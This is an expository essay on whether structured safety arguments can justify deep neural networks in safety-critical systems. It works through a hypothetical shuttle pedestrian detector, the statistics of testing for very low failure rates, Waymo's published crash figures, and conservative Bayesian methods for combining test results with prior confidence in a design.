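# Objections to using structured safety arguments to justify deep learning in safety-critical systems

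## Assurance cases and what is different about deep learning

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated critical property. When that property is safety, it is called a safety case. The rail, nuclear, air traffic control, medical device, offshore oil and defence industries use safety cases, and standards or regulators require them in several of these industries. Developers have recently begun to write them for systems that contain deep neural networks. Critics argue that no safety case can justify giving a neural network a safety function, one whose failure can directly lead to harm or whose purpose is to prevent harm.

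Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces assurance cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. These accidents led to recommendations that somebody should have to argue explicitly that such a system is safe. The older way to assure a system was to follow a standard. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that a standard essentially lists the evidence to produce, without explaining why that evidence shows the system is safe. An assurance case has to give this explanation, so its writers can adapt it to an unusual system or a new technique for which no list exists yet.

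Machine learning is such a technique, and the established car safety standards do not fully apply to it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety cases because the field has no settled safety practice for developers to follow. Feifel's (2025) doctoral thesis on camera-based pedestrian detection goes further and equates achieving safe detection with providing a structured safety argument based on verifiable evidence.

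### From claim to evidence

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. Claims state properties of the system or its environment, and evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. Each step of the argument establishes a parent claim from subclaims or directly from evidence, and the steps lead up to a single top claim.

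Hawkins works through a small example, a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Before supporting this claim, the writer of the safety case has to define its terms. The pump is the one in a named design document, routine use is what the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The writer then picks a strategy, here to argue hazard by hazard, so each of the three hazards in the hazard log (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection) becomes a subclaim. The writer treats each subclaim the same way. The one about low blood sugar, for example, might split into a claim that the pump cannot exceed the set dose and a claim that an alarm warns the nurse in time. The writer stops splitting when a claim is concrete enough for a test record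 or a calculation to support it directly.

A structured safety argument can be drawn as a tree with the conclusion at the top. Two widely used notations are Goal Structuring Notation, from the University of York, and Claims-Argument-Evidence, from the consultancy Adelard and City University in London. They differ more in their symbols than in their logic, and Rushby (2016) remarked in lecture slides that industrial cases are usually free-form anyway.

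The steps in such a tree are mostly inductive, so the evidence makes the claim above it probable without proving it. A bench test of the pump's maximum flow supports the claim about patients only if the tested pump is the same as those on the ward and the test reproduces ward conditions. Hawkins takes this point from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who held that the link between data and conclusion needs its own backing and is open to rebuttal. Most disputes about neural networks concern such links rather than the test results.

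### Where a neural network's behaviour comes from

With conventional software, engineers start from a requirement (what the system must bring about in the world), derive a specification (what the program must do), and write code to match. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three checks: that the specification meets the requirement, that the code meets the specification, and that any code the requirements did not call for does no harm. A reviewer who wants to know why a train stops at a red signal can find the code that makes it stop.

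A deep neural network comes about differently. In supervised learning, the method behind most perception systems, developers collect a training set of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, say a camera image, which in full high definition is a list of over six million numbers. Each y is the label that a correct system would give it, say the position of every pedestrian. The developers assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x), and they look for a function h that approximates f. The network supplies the general form of h, and its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, fix which particular function it is. A loss function measures how far h(x) lies from y. Training changes the weights little by little so as to reduce the total loss over the training set:

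loss(h(x₁), y₁) + loss(h(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(h(xₙ), yₙ)

No step in this procedure states a safety requirement. The code that runs the finished network multiplies inputs by weights, which are just numbers, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats. Much the same code would find tumours in scans if it held other weights. Any requirement the network meets came from the choice of images, the labels and the loss function. The developers even set the relative seriousness of a missed child and a false alarm through how they score errors. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) report in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that the score they used to choose among candidate networks encoded "essential tradeoff decisions" on which the whole team had to agree.

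For the tasks that call for deep learning, developers usually cannot write a specification after training and check the network against it. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) observe in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that a precise specification of perception is often impossible, and that learning is attractive because it can do without one. Nobody has defined, in terms of pixels, a person in a wheelchair half hidden by a hedge. Developers therefore have no specification to compare the weights with, and can only see how the network performs on examples.

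Burton and colleagues also ran an experiment that illustrates the difficulty. They trained a small image network to find pedestrians in street photographs, then searched its internal channels for ones that responded to the lower half of the body. On 383 images from Munich, the channels they list were active for the lower body in roughly 80 to 85 per cent of cases when it was visible, and in 5 to 25 per cent when the researchers masked it. Training had produced something like a leg detector, although no one had specified one. The researchers measured activity inside the network, not missed detections, so the experiment does not show how many people the network would miss when their legs are hidden. But they had to experiment on the trained network to find this detector, whereas a reviewer could find one in hand-written software by reading the source code.

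### A pedestrian detector on a shuttle

A hypothetical driverless shuttle bus carries passengers round a hospital campus at up to 20 km/h. A camera sends images to a neural network that detects pedestrians. When the network detects a person in the shuttle's path less than four seconds away (about 22 metres at full speed), a conventional program applies the brakes.

The shuttle is invented, but researchers have published work on similar systems. Borg and colleagues wrote a complete safety case for the neural network in SMIRK, a system they built that brakes a car for pedestrians on rural roads and exists only in a simulator. Even for that narrow setting, the case needed 34 documents, data sets and other items, and the team stresses that nobody should ever put SMIRK in a real vehicle. They identified two hazards. The first is a missed pedestrian, where the system fails to brake for someone,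 and the second is ghost braking, where it brakes for no one and vehicles behind may hit the car. They judged a missed pedestrian highly controllable because the driver can still brake. The shuttle has no driver, so its detector must perform the safety function alone.

The top three levels of the shuttle's argument might read:

- Top claim: Emergency braking keeps the risk of injury to pedestrians and passengers acceptably low while the shuttle runs on its campus route, in daylight, at up to 20 km/h.
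  - Claim 1: The detector reports pedestrians in the shuttle's path in time for it to stop, and fails to do so no more often than a stated rate.
    - Claim 1.1: A detector that picks up each pedestrian from 22 metres, loses no one in more than one frame out of five, and places each within 50 centimetres gives the shuttle time to stop.
    - Claim 1.2: The images used for training and testing cover the people, light, weather and obstructions on the route.
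    - Claim 1.3: The trained network performs as Claim 1.1 demands, at the stated rate.
    - Claim 1.4: It continues to do so once it is in the shuttle, and after every update.
  - Claim 2: The detector seldom reports a pedestrian who is not there.
    - Claim 2.1: False stops below a stated rate do not endanger passengers or following traffic.
    - Claim 2.2: The trained network stays below that rate.
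  - Claim 3: Whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, the shuttle stops in the distance left.
    - Claim 3.1: The braking program passes every report to the brakes within a fixed time.
    - Claim 3.2: The brakes stop a full shuttle on a wet road within the remaining distance.

The conditions in the top claim (campus route, daylight, 20 km/h) are the shuttle's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The four-second threshold comes from SMIRK. The limits on lost frames and on position come from Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, traces a requirement on a whole car ("Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing", where Ego is the car) down to its detector and then to its data. Claim 1.4 follows Picardi, Paterson and colleagues,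 who argue in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* that a claim about a trained model supports a claim about a system only when combined with claims about integration, monitoring and updates.

Claims 3.1 and 3.2 involve ordinary engineering. Reviewers can read the braking program, and technicians can load the shuttle with sandbags and measure its stopping distance. The other branches are harder to justify. Gauerhof and colleagues set numerical requirements for the detector, such as 50 metres and one frame in five, but for the completeness of the data they require a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, environmental factors, distances and partial views. Claim 1.2 therefore depends on someone's judgement of what is sufficient.

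Claim 1.3 can be put more exactly with the help of a formula from Burton and colleagues. Let A(x) mean that input x satisfies the stated assumptions (daylight, the campus route), let M(x) be the network's output, and let G(x, M(x)) mean that this output is safe for that input. For a written program one would hope to show that G holds for every x that satisfies A. For a network the claim weakens to a probability:

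P( G(x, M(x)) given A(x) ) > p

Nobody can observe this probability directly. The developers observe a score on a finite set of test images, and the argument has to show that a score above the target means the probability exceeds p. It must also connect p, which concerns single images or short sequences, to the rate in Claim 1, which concerns people and hours of service. Paterson and colleagues do this for stop signs. They start from a tolerable number of missed signs per thousand miles, then use the number of signs a car meets and the number of frames showing each one to derive a requirement for correct detection in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres.

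### The general objection

Different critics attack different parts of such a tree. Put together, their points make one argument:

1. A safety function needs a very low failure rate. For commercial aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby give about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.
2. Testing alone cannot show such a rate.
3. The other usual ground for confidence, an understanding of the design, is missing for neural networks.
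4. Test results carry over to operation only under assumptions that nobody can verify.
5. The argument format hides these gaps from the people who write and review the case.

Therefore an assurance case cannot justify giving a neural network a safety function.

In the shuttle example, premise 1 sets the rate in Claim 1, and premises 2 and 3 together count against Claim 1.3. Testing alone cannot establish a very low failure rate for conventional software either, so engineers also examine how the program works. Premise 2 is therefore a particular problem for neural networks only if premise 3 is also true. The two premises also rely on the unstated assumption that testing and understanding the design, alone or combined, are the only available grounds for the claim.

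Premise 4 challenges Claims 1.2 and 1.4 even if the required failure rate is not extremely low. A critic could accept a target of one failure in a thousand demands, which testers can demonstrate with a manageable number of trials, and still deny that success on the test images is evidence of how the system will perform on a foggy morning in its second year of service.

Premise 5 is about people. The best-known example is the official review of the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft, which condemned the aircraft's safety case as a paperwork exercise. If premise 5 is true, a convincing safety case is poor evidence that the people who wrote it have dealt with the other four premises. Premises 1 to 4 do not depend on premise 5.

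### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who make this objection may mean that today's arguments are weak, that no argument could succeed, or that the component must not be used. These claims need different support.

The claim that today's safety arguments are weak concerns existing safety cases and how people write them. It can be supported by finding holes in those cases and answered by writing a better one. Hawkins takes a similar view of safety cases in general, not only those for machine learning, holding that practice is mixed and that a better process for building them would repair much of it.

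The claim that no argument could succeed is far stronger, because one sound case for one neural safety function would refute it and no number of bad cases would establish it. Anyone defending it has to rule out methods that nobody has tried yet, as well as narrower claims about easier tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only that the necessary understanding and assurance are "currently infeasible" for machine learning. They mention recent progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but think it falls well short of what assurance needs. Much of the disagreement is about how long assurance will remain infeasible.

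The conclusion that the component must not be used is about what to do, so it needs a rule to connect it to the other conclusions, for instance that nobody may deploy a safety function without an adequate case for it. Someone who holds that rule could demand a ban today while expecting a good argument in ten years. It is also possible to think that no argument for the detector will ever succeed and still let the shuttle run, provided that the top claim does not rest on the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby take nearly this second position. They do not believe that machine learning components can be strongly assured by themselves, but they would still use them behind guards, which are components that check another component's output at run time and block or replace it when it is unsafe. In the shuttle's tree, that would mean rewriting Claim 1 so that it is no longer about the detector alone.

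## How much testing a required failure rate demands

Claim 1 in the shuttle's argument is that the detector misses pedestrians "no more often than a stated rate". Somebody has to choose that rate, and a rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing to support.

### Where required rates come from

The rules for commercial aircraft require that a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby derive their figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) from this rule, since a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a system has about one chance in ten of causing a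 catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many such systems.

The same paper mentions a stricter requirement, for a processor in urban trains that must fail less than once in 10¹² hours. Engineers usually state the requirement for a reactor's shutdown system per demand, because the system acts only when something else has gone wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and report that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system with a probability of failure on demand of at most 10⁻⁹.

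The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. For functions that act only on demand, SIL 1 covers failure rates from one in 10 demands to one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, and SIL 4 ends at one failure in 100,000 demands. For functions that work continuously, the bands run from 10⁻⁵ failures per hour at the lenient end of SIL 1 to 10⁻⁹ at the strict end of SIL 4.

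Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby put American road deaths at about 40,000 a year, or a little over ten per billion miles. A driverless car ten times safer would cause one death per billion miles, which at an average of 30 mph is about three deaths in 100 million hours. They doubt that the public would accept even that, and think the target might have to be 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers, which is at least as strict as the aircraft requirement.

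All these figures apply to whole systems or to functions within them, and the requirement for a single component can be quite different. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, note that the American aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, allowed no claim of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. A reactor that relies on such software can meet a far stricter target only if separate mechanisms back it up.

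Engineers derive a component's allowed failure rate from the system's. In the shuttle example, suppose the hospital tolerates one injured pedestrian per 50,000 hours of service. Engineers assign half of this allowance to the brakes and the braking program, which leaves the detector one injury per 100,000 hours. If somebody walks into the shuttle's path once an hour, and nine out of ten people the detector misses get out of the way, the detector may miss one pedestrian in 10,000, a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. These inputs are invented, but a real safety case would need an estimate of each one, and an error in any of them would make the target wrong too.

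### The zero-failure bound

The best result a test can produce is no failures at all, so it makes sense to ask how long a perfect test must last. Assume that every input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that n inputs cause no failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the system handles K inputs an hour, it handles Kt in t hours. For small p, the probability of no failures in that time is very nearly e^(−rt), where r = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

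Now suppose that the true rate is r or worse. The chance of seeing no failures in t hours is at most e^(−rt). The tester makes this chance 5 per cent and solves for t:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

A system with a failure rate of r or worse would survive a test of length 3/r without failure at most one time in twenty, which is what it means to claim a rate below r with 95 per cent confidence. If p is instead the probability of failure per demand, the same calculation gives about 3/p failure-free demands.

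For a rate of one failure in a thousand hours, the system must run for 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months on one machine. One in a million takes 3 million hours, which is 342 years on one machine or four months on a thousand. One in a billion takes 3 billion hours, or 342 years on a thousand machines. The table applies the bound to the lenient end of each safety integrity level, which is the least a developer would have to show.

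| Level | Failure probability per demand, below | Failure-free demands | Failure rate per hour, below | Failure-free hours (years on one machine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000) |

To demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per demand, the shuttle's detector has to detect 30,000 pedestrians in a row. In ordinary service, with one pedestrian an hour and 3,000 hours a year, that would take one shuttle ten years. Staging 200 encounters a day on a test track would shorten this to five months, provided the staged encounters resembled the real ones. If the hospital required a rate a hundred times lower, testing on the track would take 41 years.

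If one failure occurs during the test, the number of tests needed grows from 3/r to about 4.7/r, so Bloomfield and Rushby overstate the increase when they call the number needed once failures occur "astronomical". This formula holds only if the developers leave the software unchanged. Developers would not leave a known fault in a pedestrian detector, and repairing it creates a new version with no test record of its own.

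### The results of 1993

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record says about the future. They took a tester with no prior opinion about the failure rate, who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after n failure-free hours, the odds of surviving n more are about even. Someone who knows nothing else about an aircraft system must therefore watch it run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds that it will run for a billion more. Bloomfield and Rushby convert a billion hours to about 115,000 years.

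This agrees with the 3/r bound. Under the same model of ignorance, a tester who has seen 3/r hours without failure can hold a 95 per cent degree of belief that the failure rate is below r, and the program has a three-in-four chance of running a further 1/r hours without failing. A tester who already has good reasons to trust the program can claim more, but those reasons must come from something other than the test.

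Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether finding and fixing bugs reduces the testing needed. For one command and control system, a statistical model estimated the average time to the next failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimate was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had produced less than a fourfold improvement, probably because frequent faults show up first, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

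Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would have to run a single copy for over a million years on average to see one failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. They then fitted a bug-fixing model to six experimental programs and extended the trend down to the required rate. The estimated time to find the last bug that had to be fixed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

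Redundancy does not avoid this problem either, because separately written programs may not fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, so modest tests of each version would seem to support a very low failure rate for the whole system. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. Testers who cannot assume independence have to measure joint failures directly, and an acceptable rate of joint failure is too low to measure.

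Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 months of testing to demonstrate the failure rates required of aircraft. They set this case aside because flight control systems process ten or more inputs a second. It matters more now, because a function like emergency braking gets few demands and cheap computing can simulate millions of them. Littlewood and Strigini accept in their 2011 paper that simulation has made far larger tests feasible. They argue that the limit is then how far we can trust the simulator and the procedure that judges each answer right or wrong. A simulator might generate three million pedestrians for the shuttle in a few weeks and still depict wet raincoats inaccurately.

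The 2011 paper also corrects a common misreading of the earlier one, that nobody can justify claiming a failure probability below a fixed limit, often given as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini say they never set such a limit, and call the idea that the same limits apply to every system "absurd". The failure probability a developer can justify depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for.

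### Mileage for driverless cars

The best-known application of this arithmetic to cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about twelve and a half years. Estimating a fleet's actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not establish a fleet's safety by test driving before release.

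Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost exactly the smaller distance, mostly by carrying paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its figures, the cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

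The evidence on injury crashes is strong. Even at the upper 95 per cent limit, the rate for the three most serious crashes is about a seventh of the human one. Waymo compiled these figures itself, and its human benchmark for injuries includes a correction for crashes that people do not report to the police. But a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, also found that the robotaxis crashed less often. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the institute found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, although in Austin the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than people did.

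Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, so its most severe category combines them with serious injuries. An Arizona newspaper article, *Data* (2026), describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit and killed the rider. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, because the human figures do too. If the motorcyclist's death were the only one, the 95 per cent upper limit on the fleet's rate would be about 17 deaths per billion miles, which is higher than the human average. The cars may well be much safer than that, but they have not driven enough miles to show it.

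Supporting a claim to be ten times safer than human drivers would take 3 billion miles without a death. The fleet added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, it would need 15 years to drive that far, and 150 years to support a claim to be a hundred times safer.

Small fleets show the same effect. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* (2026) reports that Singapore's self-driving vehicles caused no injuries or deaths in the first nine months of the year. By the 3/r rule, a clean record over 190,000 km (about 118,000 miles) rules out only rates above 25 injury crashes per million miles, which is nearly seven times the human rate that Waymo uses for American cities.

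Even a large record supports claims only about the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that California banned the company's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The 271 million miles provided no evidence about that hazard. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complains more broadly in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and understate the importance of unusual cases.

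### What a software update does to the count

The derivation of 3/r assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. An update breaks this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair may introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how bad it could be. Strictly, testing must start again from zero for each new version.

Waymo changes its software over time. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes two recalls that together covered hazards on freeways and at junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo updated its cars to correct their handling of hand signals between mid-September and early November. The published mileage ends in June, so none of it comes from the corrected software. The 4,488 recalled vehicles also ran two generations of the driving system.

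How much this matters depends on how common the outcome is. The fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, or about 17 million a month. Human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars, at their past rate, would have about 11. One month is therefore enough to show whether a new version is still much better than people at avoiding injury crashes. Human drivers would have only three or four crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, so the company would need a month with none to support even a marginal claim that the new version was better. The expected number of deaths with human drivers is about 0.2, so a month without a death provides almost no evidence about the new version's fatality rate. A company that updates its software every month could continue indefinitely without gathering useful evidence about the fatality rate of any single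 version.

To use the older miles, the company has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. That argument can be good, but it depends on knowing what changed. For a small edit to hand-written code, reviewers can read the changed lines and work out what else they affect. Retraining a network can alter every weight, so the developers have to test the new network against the old one instead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults improves safety over the long run, even when some repairs go wrong. This supports the practice of updating, but it does not establish how safe the next version is.

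### How far the objection reaches

The objection holds at the failure rates required of aircraft. No testing programme before release will produce 3 billion failure-free hours, and a larger fleet doesn't solve the problem, because a fleet large enough to accumulate those hours would already be carrying the public. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that people may decide to put such a system into service with limited confidence in it, but should recognise that this is a decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence cannot settle.

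The objection does not hold when the required failure rate is modest. The shuttle's detector needs 30,000 demands without a failure, and a test track can supply them. To reject the resulting claim, a critic has to show that the staged pedestrians were unlike the real ones, or that 10⁻⁴ was the wrong target. Other neural networks may face requirements this mild. Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as an example in 1993, since human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot might reduce the risk to patients.

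The objection applies equally to hand-written software, which both 1993 papers were about. Aviation authorities had already accepted the point. Their guidelines for airborne software set no numerical failure probability for software errors, because they held that no available method could support one, and required good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this inadequate. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by software that failed to meet its requirements. The fatal accidents involving software came from faulty requirements.

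Critics of neural networks can use this record, because it suggests that reading and analysing code achieved what testing could not. But it does not show how much code review contributed. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence on whether recommended practices work, and that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what failure rate could be claimed for a system that followed them. So trust in conventional software also rests on grounds that nobody has properly measured. If the hospital sets the shuttle the stricter target of one miss in a million and the test track delivers 30,000 clean demands, testing has supplied a hundredth of the evidence needed, and some other kind has to supply the rest.

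## Combining test results with prior confidence in the design

In the shuttle example, testing could supply only a hundredth of the evidence for a target of one miss in a million. The gap is wider for airliners. A new airliner makes perhaps a thousand test flights before certification, and aircraft of its type may then make a billion flights in service. Regulators let it fly because they also gain confidence from examining its design.

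### How regulators certify aircraft software

Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a guideline that sets objectives such as tracing every requirement to the code. The most critical software, Level A, has to meet 71 objectives, and Level D, three levels below it, 26. None of these objectives measures a failure rate. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, want both evidence of good production and independent checks that include statistical testing, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

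Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, tried to explain what the 71 objectives achieve. Reviewers who read requirements and code may find a fault, but they cannot tell from the page how often it would cause a failure. They also expect to find no faults at this stage, and would distrust the whole development if they did. Rushby and colleagues proposed that each extra objective raises confidence in one fixed claim, that the software contains no fault able to cause a serious failure. Let q be the probability that this claim is true, and let p be the chance of failure on each flight if it is false. The chance of completing m flights without a failure is then

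q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ᵐ

The second term shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the first does not change. If q is 0.99, the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of running without failure for the whole life of the aircraft type, even though nobody has measured p. Examining the design can therefore support a claim that no feasible amount of testing could.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, count as faults only those that would violate a safety requirement in the intended use, so a misspelt message on a screen does not count. They also point out that q has a practical advantage over a failure rate, which changes when some inputs become more common. Fault-free software stays fault-free as long as the range of inputs and the correct responses remain the same.

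Rushby and colleagues offered this account as a hypothesis. To test it, they suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 compliant systems would ever fail, and counting how many systems in service had failed. They had not yet established what value of q the objectives justify. The q for aircraft software is therefore also a judgement, although a long safety record supports it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

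If q is 0.95, there is still a one in twenty chance that the software has a fault, so we also need evidence that such a fault would not bring down an aircraft in the first week. Testing can help provide this evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo show how to combine test results with q using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case consistent with the results and partial prior beliefs.

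The assessor begins by stating only q. Ordinary Bayesian inference would also require a probability for each failure rate the system might have if it is faulty. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply these. People judge probabilities well when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but software experts rarely learn the true failure rate of a highly reliable system.

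Now suppose that a faulty system would fail r times per hour. A fault-free system is certain to pass a test of n hours, and a faulty one passes with probability e^(−rn). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system which has passed will run for another m hours without failure is

[q + (1 − q)e^(−r(n+m))] / [q + (1 − q)e^(−rn)]

Nobody knows r, so the assessor picks the value that makes this chance lowest. If r is large, the test would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if r is tiny, the fault is unlikely to show up in the next m hours, so the worst value lies in between. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that a more complicated belief about the failure rate could not give a lower result.

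Take q = 0.95, a clean test of 10,000 hours and a prediction for the next 100,000. The worst r is about one failure in 41,000 hours. A system with that fault has a 78 per cent chance of passing the test, and a 7 per cent chance of passing it and then surviving the next 100,000 hours as well. The calculation is

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.069) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784) = 0.964

so the chance of a failure is at most 3.6 per cent. With q = 0.5, the same test leaves a chance of about 40 per cent. Only the ratio of m to n matters, so these percentages apply to tests of any length.

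| Prior probability of no faults (q) | Worst-case chance of failure in the next n hours | In the next 10n hours | In any period, however long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 0.7% | 1% |

The last column is 1 − q, which the assessor could have claimed without running a test. For a period ten times the length of the test, testing lowers the figure only from 5 to 3.6 per cent, or from 50 to 40, so the result depends mostly on the prior. Testing lowers the figure more for shorter periods. An assessor with no prior opinion, using the formula from 1993, would put the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours at ten in eleven.

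Filling the gap in the prior with a neutral assumption can make the prediction far too optimistic. For example, suppose we assume that a faulty system is equally likely to have any failure probability per demand between 0 and 1. This looks pessimistic, because the average faulty system would then fail half the time. But a system that bad would fail almost at once, so a few clean tests would nearly rule it out.

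A single failure reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero and invalidates the argument. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is right, because engineers would normally withdraw and repair the product, and the repaired version would need a new prior.

### Extending confidence year by year

A prediction for 100,000 hours covers only a small part of the billion hours in an aircraft type's life. Bloomfield and Rushby extend it by bootstrapping, using each period of safe operation to justify the next. A new type has few aircraft in its first year and might fly 100,000 hours, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough if q is 0.95. After a safe first year, the total is 110,000 hours, which supports 1.1 million more. At that rate, the fifth step would take the total past a billion.

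Bishop and colleagues worked out how quickly a fleet could grow under this scheme. With q = 0.92, a clean record gives 95 per cent confidence in about five times as much future operation. For a fleet of constant size, one clean year covers the next five. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operating hours grow with the square of time, so one clean year covers only about the next year and a half. If the factory doubles its output after five years, the period covered at that point falls from 7.2 years to 5.8. They think the method suits specialised vehicles on closed sites, such as heavy trucks in an open mine, much better than cars for the general public.

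Koopman objects that the earliest users bear the most risk. In a talk called *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that road users face undue risk both from schemes based on mileage alone and from "probably perfect" schemes, which start from high prior confidence (q) in the design. In his slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that testing on public roads without a safety driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix this. He would rather build up the safety case step by step than build up mileage. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence, a milder position than in his talk.

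The 3.6 per cent chance of failure over 100,000 hours averages 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 360 times the rate required of aircraft. This is a worst case, but nobody could rule it out in the first year. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early adopters bear more risk. They consider this ethical as long as the risk in every period is low enough to tolerate and successful operation keeps reducing the estimate. This argument depends on q. If the justified value were 0.5, the worst-case chance of a failure in the first year would be 40 per cent, which nobody would call tolerable. Pedestrians would also share the risk without having agreed to it.

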